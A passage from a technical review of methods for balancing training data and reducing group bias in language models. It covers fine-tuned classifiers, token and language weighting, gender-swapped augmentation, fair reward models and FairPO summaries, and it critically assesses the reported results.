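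Fine-tuning worked better than demonstrations. Averaged over both models and the three altered datasets, the parity gap was 42% smaller than with the prompt-based methods, the equal-opportunity gap was 54% smaller, and accuracy was 11% higher. Much of the improvement in fairness came from altering the data, which reduced the parity gap by about 40% in both models compared with ordinary fine-tuning and lowered accuracy by just over 2%.

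The largest effects were on COMPAS by race, shown here for GPT-4o-mini.

| Fine-tuning data | Balanced accuracy | Parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.0% | 43.2 | 61.8 |
| Correlation tuning | 66.3% | 11.7 | 5.1 |
| LTDD | 59.8% | 8.7 | 15.2 |
| FairMask | 66.7% | 20.9 | 15.6 |

After ordinary fine-tuning on the same records, GPT-4o-mini had an equal-opportunity gap of 61.8 points and Qwen2.5-7B had a gap of 11.7 points. Because the data were identical, the difference must come from the models or the way they were trained. Correlation tuning removed nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's gap and lowered balanced accuracy by less than a point. This is the best evidence so far that changing the link between group and class in the fine-tuning data can help a language model. It is also a better guide to what joint balancing might do than the experiments that resampled by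 group alone.

The effect was not consistent, however. On the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, correlation tuning reduced GPT-4o-mini's parity gap only from 16.8 points to 16.1. LTDD reduced it to 1.7 points, but balanced accuracy dropped from 79.4% to 57.4%, not far above the 50% a model would get by giving everyone the same answer.

Fine-tuning was not significantly fairer than the conventional methods in any of 18 comparisons, but it predicted significantly better in 9 of 24. On average, it cost $8.32 and took 1.1 hours per task and method. Based on these results, a lender with thousands of labelled records in a table has little reason to replace a conventional classifier.

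A language model is more useful as a classifier when some of the information is text. Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, worked with a charity that helps homeless people and used Llama models to predict which of four levels of housing each of 471 clients would reach. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter version raised accuracy from 23.2% to 70.2%, but it also raised the average difference between a group's true positive rate and the overall rate from 1.2 points to 7.1. A random forest trained on the same records had the same average difference as the fine-tuned model, so the language model may simply have learned the disparities in the data.

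Adding summaries of outreach workers' notes cut that difference to 2.1 points but also lowered accuracy to 68.6%. Men outnumbered women by about four to one, so Lee and colleagues also tried oversampling, adding synthetic records of women until there were about 70% as many women as men. They report no consistent gain in accuracy or fairness but give no figures. The test set had only about 70 people, roughly 14 of them women, so even a substantial benefit could have gone unnoticed. Like the GPT-3.5 experiment, this one changed the size of the groups but not the outcomes within them.

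### Balancing with low-rank adapters

Updating every parameter of a large model is expensive, so many developers train a low-rank adapter instead. It leaves each original matrix of parameters W as it is and adds a correction built from two much smaller matrices:

output = W x + (α / r) × B A x

Here x is the input to that part of the model, r is the number of columns in B and rows in A, and α sets the size of the correction. Only A and B change during training. If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 32, A and B together contain 1.6% as many numbers as W. The loss function stays the same, so a developer can weight it by cell as before.

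Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis*, tested weights of this kind on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes images as well as text. The task was to say whether a photograph of the retina showed glaucoma, an eye disease. About 90% of the patients were non-Hispanic, 4% were Hispanic, and the ethnicity of the rest was unknown. Each group's weight was

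w = min(N / n, 10)

where n is the size of the group and N the size of the dataset. Without the limit of 10, Hispanic patients would have had a weight of 23, and batches containing only minority patients made the loss jump to as much as 30 times its normal level.

The weights reduced the largest difference in accuracy between the ethnic groups from 3.80 points to 1.17. However, overall accuracy was only 53.15% on a yes-or-no question, up from 50.15% before any fine-tuning. The test set contained about 86 Hispanic patients, so their accuracy has a standard error of 5.4 points, which is larger than either gap. Each gap also comes from a single training run. The experiment shows that a developer can train an adapter with group weights, but it doesn't show that the weights made diagnosis fairer.

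*FairLLaVA* (2026) also reports mixed results for reweighting and oversampling, though for writing medical reports rather than classification. None of these studies cleanly tests the most obvious candidate, a text-only language model fine-tuned through an adapter with joint or Kamiran–Calders weights. A lender that tries it should watch the training accuracy in each cell, since an adapter with 20 million trainable parameters may well memorise a few thousand records.

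### Toxic comments and fairness penalties

When a platform uses a language model to remove toxic comments, a false positive removes someone's harmless comment. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (Atwood, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) measured how often PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, misclassified harmless comments that mention different religions as toxic. A comment counted as harmless only if no human rater had called it toxic.

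PaLM 2 wrongly flagged harmless comments about Muslims 89% more often than those about Christians, and comments about Jews 48% more often. A second classifier, a logistic regression on the activations in PaLM 2's last layer, was trained on about 405,000 labelled comments. It ranked comments by toxicity more accurately overall, but the differences grew to 124% and 71%, so training on task data can widen gaps between groups as well as narrow them.

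Atwood and colleagues tried three fairness instructions in the prompt, ranging from a general request to be fair to one that named the group concerned. But false positive rates for comments about Muslims and Jews stayed about 40% above those for comments about Christians.

Cherepanova and colleagues had more success with instructions, which they found by automated search. A language model proposed a new instruction 100 times, each time given the results of earlier ones. On the Adult data, the best instruction for Llama 3 8B raised the ratio between women's and men's rates of positive predictions from 0.78 to 0.94, with no loss of accuracy. Their goal was easier to put into words, because an instruction can ask for equal rates directly, whereas a model's false positive rate can't be worked out from a single comment. They also chose the best instructions by their parity on the test set, which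 makes the results look better than they would be on new people.

Two other remedies worked for PaLM 2. The first adds a penalty to the loss while training the classifier on the last layer. Shen and colleagues also added a penalty on the biographies, but this one measures how far apart the scores of harmless comments are for the two groups. The second leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a small correction model, whose log-odds are added to the classifier's. The correction model computes this shift from the text of each comment, so the system doesn't need group labels when it is in use.

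Both remedies narrowed the gap without much loss of performance, and the penalty generally gave the better trade-off where it was usable. A correction model trained for the smaller version of PaLM 2 also made the larger version fairer, though with a greater loss of performance.

Atwood and colleagues' second classifier is well suited to balancing, though they did not test it. It is a logistic regression on fixed inputs, so cell weights affect it much as they affect any simple model. Han and colleagues used the same arrangement with BERT. The one difference from other simple models is that the inputs come from pretraining. If those inputs represent comments about a small religion poorly, weighting the regression cannot restore the missing information.

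### Correcting a closed model from outside

The makers of many leading models do not release the parameters or the numbers in the last layer. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, developed a method that needs only the probabilities of the model's answers. For the lender, it would work like this:

1. Ask the model whether the applicant will repay. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.30.
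2. Ask which group the applicant belongs to, first supposing that they repay and then supposing that they default. Suppose the probabilities of group B are 0.2 and 0.4.
3. Multiply these to get a probability for each cell: 0.24 for a repayer in group A, 0.06 for a repayer in group B, 0.42 for a defaulter in group A and 0.28 for a defaulter in group B.
4. Use past applicants with known groups and outcomes to calibrate these four numbers with a logistic regression.
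5. Train a small classifier on the calibrated numbers, with a limit on the gap between groups.

The model is asked about the group because the most accurate classifier under such a limit depends only on these probabilities, if they are correct. The lender does not need to know a new applicant's group, because the model's estimate is used instead.

Xian and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4o and three open models, using two sets of census records, COMPAS, the online biographies and the toxic comments. It gave good trade-offs between accuracy and fairness on all five datasets. On the Adult census data, with fewer than 1,000 labelled examples, it did better than training a fair classifier on the original features or on the last layer of an open model. With more examples it stopped improving, because four numbers cannot capture all the information in a person's record. Training on the original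 features then worked better, and training on the last layer worked best with the most data.

Asking the model to predict a person's group usually helped, but not always. On COMPAS, its predictions of race had a balanced accuracy of only 66%, so they added little. On the biographies, asking was hardly necessary because a person's sex could already be predicted from the probabilities for the 28 occupations, with a balanced accuracy of 88%.

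The method has two drawbacks for a lender. It estimates every applicant's group, and that estimate may itself count as sensitive data if the attribute is ethnicity. It also needs probabilities, which some services do not provide. The lender could ask the same question many times and count the answers, but with 20 repetitions an estimated probability of 0.40 has a standard error of 11 percentage points. If the lender knows each applicant's group and may lawfully use it, the first question is enough, and the lender then only needs to calibrate the answers and choose a threshold for each group.

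## Language models that generate text

A lender might also use a language model to write letters to applicants or answer their questions. The case for balancing a classifier depends on four assumptions: the classes are known, each person's group is known, the output leads to one decision, and the people the model will serve come from one population. Most of these do not hold when a model writes free text.

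A credit model assigns one of two labels, but a language model asked to write a letter has no fixed list of correct outputs, and applying a threshold to its probabilities cannot produce one. A lender's records may include each applicant's sex, while a web page in a training corpus may mention several people or none, and may not reveal who wrote it. The same language model may also write software in one country and give medical advice in another, so no single test sample represents its users.

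Some of the assumptions still hold in narrower settings. Software can usually identify the language of a text, so developers can balance the data by language. A company that uses a model for a single task can describe the people it serves. Training on human preferences includes a classification step.

### The next token as the class

A language model picks each token from a fixed vocabulary, so in a literal sense it is a classifier with one class per token. The models that Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained for *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* choose among 131,000. Training minimises the average cross-entropy on the tokens that actually came next:

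L = −(1/T) Σ w_i × log P(x_i | earlier tokens)

T is the number of tokens and x_i is the token in position i. In ordinary training every weight w_i is 1, so common tokens dominate the loss just as common classes do. *MiLe Loss* (2023) calls this "essentially a class imbalance problem", but points out one difference, that several next tokens can be valid at once. After "I like playing", the training text may continue with "basketball", but a model that gives some probability to "chess" has not made a mistake.

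Class balancing would give every token in the vocabulary the same total weight. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) uses a loss of this kind, which averages the loss for each token type and then averages across types. A model trained with fully balanced weights would generate nonsense. Suppose that "the" makes up 5% of a corpus and a rare word makes up one token in a million. Each occurrence of the rare word then gets 50,000 times the weight of each "the". Where "the" is a million times as likely as the rare word, a model that fitted the weighted data perfectly would treat "the" as only 20 times as likely. A thousand such words would together be 50 times as likely as "the".

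Developers therefore use much milder weights, usually for purposes other than fairness. Li, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, multiply the number of times a token occurs in its own text by

log[(1 + N) / (1 + d)] + 1

where d is the number of texts containing the token among the N most recent ones. With N = 128, this factor is 1 for a token that appears in every text and 5.2 for one that appears in a single text. In fine-tuning tests on five models, the weights shortened the longest passages that models reproduced word for word by 14% on average, without making them worse at predicting new text. The tests did not measure differences between groups.

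### Why equal weights change the text itself

Suppose that a corpus follows "the nurse said that" with "she" 90% of the time and "he" 10% of the time, and ignore all other continuations. Giving the two pronouns equal total weight means a weight of 0.56 for each "she" and 5 for each "he". If q is the model's probability of "she", the weighted loss is

−0.5 log q − 0.5 log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.5. The model used to write "he" in about 10 of every 100 such sentences and now writes it in about 50.

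After class balancing, the lender could move its threshold to keep its decisions unchanged. But a text generator samples from its probabilities, so changing them changes what it writes. Correcting the probabilities afterwards, as the lender did before setting interest rates, would return the probability of "she" to 90% and undo the balancing.

A generator's temperature setting can't replace a threshold. The generator raises each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales them all to sum to 1. A temperature of 0.7 would turn a 90% probability of "she" into 96%, and a temperature near zero would produce "she" every time. A very high temperature would bring the two pronouns close to 50%, but it would also even out the probabilities of all other words.

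Equal weights can also cause errors in sentences where the right pronoun is clear. If the text has already called the nurse Maria, "she" might have a probability of 99%. Weights that apply to all sentences about nurses would still divide the odds of "she" by 9, which lowers its probability to 92%. The model would then get Maria's pronoun wrong about 8 times in 100 instead of once.

Weighting pronouns by the inverse of their frequency in the whole corpus would leave the link between occupation and pronoun unchanged. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) reports that male terms made up 2.07% of a training corpus and female terms 1.03%. If pronouns had the same ratio, class balancing would give "she" twice the weight of "he". The share of "she" after "the nurse said that" would rise from 90% to 95%, and the share of "he" in a similar sentence about engineers would fall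 from 90% to 82%. The ratio between the two occupations' odds would stay at 81, just as class balancing left the lender's odds ratio at 2.67. To weaken the link, a developer has to balance combinations of occupation and pronoun.

The 50% target is itself open to question, since a developer might instead want pronouns to match the share of women among nurses, either nationally or where the user lives. A developer can at least compare a credit decision with the recorded outcome, but a sentence about an invented nurse has no true pronoun to compare with.

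### Weighting languages and sources in pretraining

Pretraining corpora combine web pages, books, code and other sources, and the developer chooses how often training draws from each. This is oversampling applied to whole texts. Several methods use small trial models to search for proportions that improve overall performance rather than equality between groups.

Languages are the clearest case of balancing. If n is the amount of text in a language, a common rule draws from that language with probability

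p ∝ n^α

With α = 1, languages keep their natural proportions, and with α = 0 they all get equal shares. Some papers give a temperature τ = 1/α instead. The exponent α is usually about 0.3, and *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) still uses that value.

In a corpus of two languages, one with 1% of the text, α = 0.3 gives the smaller language

0.01^0.3 / (0.01^0.3 + 0.99^0.3) = 0.20

or 20% of the training data. The increase depends on the other languages. If English had half of the text and 50 other languages had 1% each, the rule would raise each of those only to 1.9%, while English would fall to 6%.

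When the amount of training is fixed, increasing the small language's share reduces the larger language's. If training covers 100 billion tokens and only one billion exist in the small language, a 20% share means going through the same text 20 times, which risks overfitting. The larger language loses about a fifth of its training.

Weighting by language has a different effect from weighting pronouns. It multiplies the weight of every continuation of a Swahili sentence by the same number, so with unlimited data and a large enough model, the probabilities of the next Swahili word would not change. For the same reason, balancing the total weight of groups A and B did not change the lender's thresholds. Any benefit comes from the model learning Swahili better, which matters because real models have limited capacity and see little Swahili.

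Foroutan and colleagues measured any loss in English performance from training on other languages. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They kept English at 40% of the tokens and divided the rest among 25 to 400 other languages, either in natural proportions or with α = 0.3.

| Other languages | English loss, natural | English loss, α = 0.3 | English benchmarks, natural | English benchmarks, α = 0.3 |
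|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 50.1% | 43.2% |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 49.3% | 43.8% |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 49.6% | 42.1% |

Flattening the proportions lowered English benchmark scores by 5.5 to 7.5 points, although every model was trained on the same amount of English. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English benefits from related languages with plenty of text, such as German and French, which get a larger share under natural proportions. Their explanation does not account for why the loss was almost the same with 25 languages.

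With the flattened mixture, the average loss on non-English text also rose by up to 0.1 as the number of languages grew from 25 to 400, while it stayed stable under natural proportions. The researchers attribute the rise to text in very rare languages, which is often of poor quality and which flattening repeats many times.

Other teams report that oversampling helps rare languages but hurts common ones. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), about a model with 1.5 billion parameters, compares exponents of 0.7 and 0.3. The smaller exponent improved perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, where lower is better) from 3.55 to 3.22 in a low-resource language but worsened it from 7.47 to 8.42 in a high-resource one. The developers cared more about languages with plenty of text, so they decided against oversampling. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision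 Language Models* (2025) raised each of seven rare languages to 1% of the training data, which for Maori meant a thousandfold increase. Performance improved in the rare languages and fell slightly in the common ones.

Discarding English text, the equivalent of downsampling the majority class, may do little for other languages. When Foroutan and colleagues held the training data at 100 billion tokens, other languages did worse once English made up more than about 40% of it. When they instead kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English, raising English to 60% of the data did not harm performance in the other languages. The amount of text in a language mattered more than its share, so removing English helps only if the developer uses the freed training time on other languages. Foroutan and colleagues recommend collecting and cleaning text in rare languages over adjusting proportions.

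### Adding gender-swapped text

Counterfactual data augmentation copies sentences that contain gendered words and swaps those words in the copies. In the nurse example, copying the 90 sentences with "she" and the 10 with "he" adds 90 with "he" and 10 with "she", so each pronoun appears in 100 sentences.

The augmented corpus also contains equal numbers of male and female terms alongside "engineer", "kind" or any other word that the swap leaves alone. This is joint balancing with new examples instead of weights. If the procedure also swaps names, the copy of the sentence about Maria will have both a man's name and "he", so the model can still learn that pronouns match names, a link that weighting could not preserve. But the swaps can also create false or odd sentences, such as ones about men's pregnancies.

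Trhlik and colleagues tested the method during pretraining. Such experiments are rare, partly because pretraining even a model like BERT takes more than 500 hours of processor time. The team used a smaller relative of BERT that takes about 30 hours to pretrain on 100 million words. They measured bias by how often the model scored a stereotyped sentence higher than its opposite.

Adding swapped copies enlarged the corpus by 59%. The model learned some aspects of language more slowly at first but ended close to normal performance, and its bias score stayed clearly lower. Four runs with different random starting points gave similar results. As a control, the team duplicated the same number of random sentences without swapping anything. This slowed learning as much but barely reduced bias, so the benefit came from the swapped content, not the extra text.

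A second method used another language model to rewrite the corpus, randomly changing references to gender and race. It reduced bias more than swapping did and slightly improved performance. Trhlik and colleagues also tried removing all sentences that a classifier had labelled toxic or hateful, about 3% of the corpus. This reduced bias substantially. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance just as much but reduced bias much less.

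These experiments are the closest to a direct test of balanced pretraining, but the model fills in missing words and does not write text. The bias score also compares pairs of prepared sentences, so it does not show whether the model would write worse letters for one group of applicants.

*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned pretrained models, including the text generator GPT-2, on news commentary with swapped gender words. In a second version, Llama 3 8B rewrote each swapped sentence to add natural context, and the team dropped the 30% of sentences scored as most ambiguous using the smaller model.

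In the table, the stereotype score is the percentage of examples in which the model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped completion than to its opposite, so 50 means no tendency either way. The language score is the percentage in which it assigns a higher probability to a meaningful completion than to a meaningless one.

| Model and method | Stereotype score | Language score |
|---|---|---|
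| GPT-2, original | 63.2 | 77.5 |
| GPT-2, swapped text | 57.3 | 69.6 |
| GPT-2, swapped and rewritten text | 56.1 | 75.3 |
| BERT, original | 60.0 | 79.9 |
| BERT, swapped text | 58.6 | 68.4 |
| BERT, swapped and rewritten text | 57.8 | 78.7 |
| BERT, gender information removed (INLP) | 49.2 | 50.3 |

The stereotype score can mislead without the language score. INLP (last row), an older method that removes information about gender from the model's internal representations, almost reached the ideal stereotype score, but the model could no longer distinguish meaningful text from nonsense. A model that guesses at random would score 50 on both measures. Part of the apparent gain from plain swapping may therefore come from damage to the model. The rewritten text reduced the stereotype score slightly more and kept most of the language score, so damage cannot explain the whole improvement.

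The effect on GPT-2's next words was small. Parihar and colleagues counted the male and female words among GPT-2's 20 most likely gendered continuations. The most common split changed from 7 male and 13 female to 8 male and 12 female, whether or not Llama had rewritten the text.

### Weighting whole examples in fine-tuning

When a developer fine-tunes a model to write answers, the simplest equivalent of loss weighting is to multiply the loss of each whole answer by a weight. Weighting a token has much the same effect as changing how often it appears in the data, which is why *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) treats token weighting as a kind of data curation. But a weight on a whole answer also applies to every common word in it. If a 200-token answer gets a weight of 9 because it contains one "he", the other 199 tokens also count nine times as much.

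An answer can also belong to several classes at once. *PVminerLLM2* (2026) describes a model that extracts coded information from what patients write. It weights each example by its rarest code:

w = max over codes k in the example of 1 / n_k

where n_k is the number of times the code appears in the training data. An example with one code that occurs 1,000 times and another that occurs 20 times gets a weight of 1/20. In practice, the developers use a smoother version of this formula. The weights depend on how rare a code is and not on who the patient is, so a group of patients benefits only if it tends to write about rare topics.

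Few studies directly test balancing by social group in text generators. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) lists language, label and demographic imbalance as the types that get the most attention, and says that resampling and reweighting improve fairness. There is plenty of evidence for languages, but few researchers have rebalanced pretraining data by gender or race, and even fewer have done so with instruction data, the example requests and answers used to train a model to be an assistant.

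Ordinary instruction data does not seem to remove the differences between demographic groups. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) scored the expertise and reading level of text that models wrote for prompts naming a demographic group and an occupation. Text from instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on expertise than text from their base models, but the ranking of the groups hardly changed. Differences in reading level by age and education grew, which may be appropriate if the model is adapting to its reader.

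### Reward models as classifiers

Many developers then train a model on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the better one a higher score r. Its probability that answer 1 is better than answer 2 is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Training minimises −log P for the answer that people chose. This is ordinary binary classification with known labels, and the raters' groups are also known if the raters describe themselves. Every comparison contains one better and one worse answer, so the classes need no balancing, but the groups may need it because one group can supply most of the comparisons.

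Suppose 80% of raters in group A prefer answer 1 to a question, but only 30% of raters in group B do. If group A supplies 90% of the comparisons, a reward model that does not see the rater's group learns a probability of 0.75 for answer 1. Weighting the groups equally lowers this probability to 0.55.

The text model then trains to earn high rewards, with a penalty β for moving away from its original behaviour. In the ideal solution, it writes each answer with a probability proportional to

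original probability × e^(r / β)

If the two answers were equally likely at first and β is 1, the model writes answer 1 in 75% of cases without balancing the raters and in 55% with balancing. If β is 0.1, it writes answer 1 in over 99.9% of cases without balancing and in 88% with it. A small penalty can therefore make the model give nearly the same answer every time, even if only a modest majority of raters prefer it, and balancing the raters only partly prevents this.

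Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, argue that balanced data does not guarantee a fair reward model, because a model can learn an unfair rule from data with fair statistics. Their method, FARO, puts the fairness requirement into the training objective. For each group g, let q_g be the average probability that the reward model gives to the answers people in that group's comparisons preferred. FARO's version of demographic parity requires

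|q_1 − q_g| ≤ γ

for every other group g, where γ is the allowed difference. During training, a penalty on each difference grows as long as the difference is too large. Two other versions also compare groups separately by whether the model ranked a pair correctly, or by a permitted attribute such as age.

The two-group example supports the argument about balanced data. Without balancing, q is 0.65 for group A and 0.40 for group B. With balanced raters, the values are 0.53 and 0.48, which leaves a gap of 5 points. A reward model that does not take the group as an input can close this gap only by giving both answers a probability of 0.5, which makes it useless for this question. The constraint can therefore level down, as fairness constraints on classifiers sometimes do.

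Data collection still matters with FARO. Choi and colleagues prove a limit on how far a trained reward model can miss its fairness target. One term of that limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the smallest group's size, so halving the term takes four times as many comparisons from that group. They say this term requires balanced data collection.

FARO was trained on PRISM, a set of preference comparisons with information about social groups, and tested with three small language models. The table shows results on the ambiguous questions in the BBQ benchmark. The text of these questions does not contain the answer, so the right response is that it is unknown. A bias score closer to zero is better.

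| Model | Bias, original | Bias, FARO parity | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, FARO parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 59.0% | 59.2% |

For free text, each language model wrote ten responses and the reward model picked one. With the version based on equalized odds, the toxicity of the chosen responses was 19% of the usual level for Gemma, but 93% for Phi-3 and 91% for Qwen.

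The comparison is with the original language models, not with an ordinary reward model trained on the same data or on a balanced version of it, so the improvement may come partly from training on PRISM. The claim about balanced data is argued but not directly tested. Choi and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, a fairer reward leads to a text model that is at least nearly as fair as one trained with an ordinary reward. In these benchmark tests, however, the reward model was used only to choose one of ten finished responses. This is a correction after training, and the closest equivalent in text generation to the lender's threshold.

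### Weighted preferences in summaries

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the text model directly, without a reward model, to make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely compared with the original model. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) adapts DPO to summaries that should represent all sides of a debate. Its groups are kinds of documents rather than demographic groups. They are negative, neutral and positive product reviews; tweets from the left, centre and right; and tweets for or against something.

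Their method, FairPO, builds each training pair in three steps:

1. The model summarises a set of documents, and a second model measures which kind the summary covers too much and which too little.
2. The model writes two more summaries, one after the removal of 10% of the documents, drawn from the overrepresented kind, and one after the same removal from the underrepresented kind.
3. The most even of the three summaries becomes the chosen one and the least even becomes the rejected one.

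The second step is a small case of downsampling, applied to the model's input instead of its training data.

FairPO then gives the chosen and rejected summaries separate weights. It tracks how strongly recent summaries overrepresent each kind of document (O) and underrepresent it (U). If C measures how much more than average the summary covers that kind, the weights are

chosen: 2 / (1 + (O/U)^(C/τ))

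rejected: 2 / (1 + (U/O)^(C/τ))

where τ controls how strongly the weights react. FairPO averages the weights over all kinds of document. Suppose that U is twice O for positive reviews, and that C and τ are both 1. A chosen summary that favours positive reviews gets a weight of 1.33 for them, because it offsets the overall tendency. A rejected summary with the same coverage gets 0.67, so training pushes less hard against it.

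The table shows average results on three datasets, each with 1,000 training examples. The first measure is unevenness within each summary. The second is unevenness across all summaries, where opposite errors can cancel out. Lower values are better for both.

| Model | Within summaries: original / DPO / FairPO | Across summaries: original / DPO / FairPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.14 / 4.72 / 4.53 | 1.30 / 0.94 / 0.50 |
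| Mistral 7B | 5.12 / 4.39 / 4.04 | 1.57 / 1.03 / 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.11 / 4.46 / 4.15 | 1.35 / 0.62 / 0.46 |

When Li and colleagues also trained without the weights, on pairs built in the same way, unevenness across summaries was 55% to 64% higher than with the full method, while unevenness within summaries rose by at most 5%. This is good evidence that weighting examples can change what a generator writes on average. Another language model rated the summaries about as fluent, relevant and accurate as before.

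Human evaluation gave weaker support for FairPO. Readers compared 30 pairs of summaries and judged FairPO's summary fairer in 18 pairs and DPO's fairer in 9. The researchers report a statistically significant difference, but a simple sign test on the 27 pairs where readers chose one summary as fairer gives a p-value of about 0.12.

### Whether a general-purpose model can be fair

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that no general-purpose language model can meet even one demanding standard of group fairness across all its uses. Their argument has four main premises:

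- Group fairness depends on a population. A language model serves many populations, and its training text does not define one.
- Different uses need different treatment of the same attribute. A lender should ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor may need it, and so may someone asking for help with an email about a conflict between men and women.
- Developers cannot remove sensitive attributes from ordinary text. Models can often infer an author's age, sex or location from the writing, and deleting every clue would distort the content.
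- Fairness does not carry over when systems are combined. Two models that are each fair can form an unfair system.

The first premise also applies to ordinary classifiers. Suppose a lender approves everyone with an income above 30,000. The rule satisfies demographic parity in a town where groups A and B have the same incomes, but not in one where their incomes differ. Only a rule that ignores all information about applicants would satisfy parity in every possible town. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 proof of this kind of result. A lender can still check its rule on its own applicants, but the developer of a general-purpose model does not know everywhere people will use it.

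The second premise is the hardest to answer by balancing data. Weights that make "he" and "she" equally likely after "nurse" affect every later use of the model, including stories in which the nurse's sex is known. In February 2024, Google's Gemini depicted historical European and American soldiers and politicians as people of varied races and sexes, even when the prompt specified a setting where nearly all of them had been white men. Outsiders could not tell how Google had caused this, but it shows that applying one rule in every context can do harm.

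The conclusion is weaker than the paper's title. Anthis and colleagues did not derive their argument mathematically, and they leave open how close a real model could come to meeting a fairness standard. A model might fall short of perfect equality in every context and still treat people much more equally than it did before. Anthis and colleagues propose evaluating models in specific contexts, linked to actual uses and harms. Once a lender specifies the task, the applicants and the attribute that defines the groups, most of the missing assumptions hold again, and the lender can measure differences between those groups.

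FairPO fits this view. It worked because the researchers knew which kinds of documents to represent and could measure coverage. They tuned it separately for each type of data and left fairness across several domains at once to future work.

FARO and gender-swapped text go somewhat further because they aim to reduce bias across many topics. But the evidence for them comes from stereotype, question-answering and toxicity tests, and Anthis and colleagues argue that good results on such tests do not amount to fairness. The results are evidence that a model stereotypes less, but they don't show that it would treat people equally in lending or medicine. Language weighting avoids much of this dispute because a model can improve at Swahili without having to treat an attribute differently in each context. Developers must still decide how much performance in common languages to give up.

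Context can matter even within a single country. *RupeeBias* (2026) tests models on economic guidance in India, in English and in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Adding an instruction to be fair and unbiased to requests for salary estimates usually reduced the differences between demographic groups, but it increased them for some models. For one model, GLM 5.1, the instruction also increased the differences in Hinglish. A lender serving customers in both languages would need to test each model in both.
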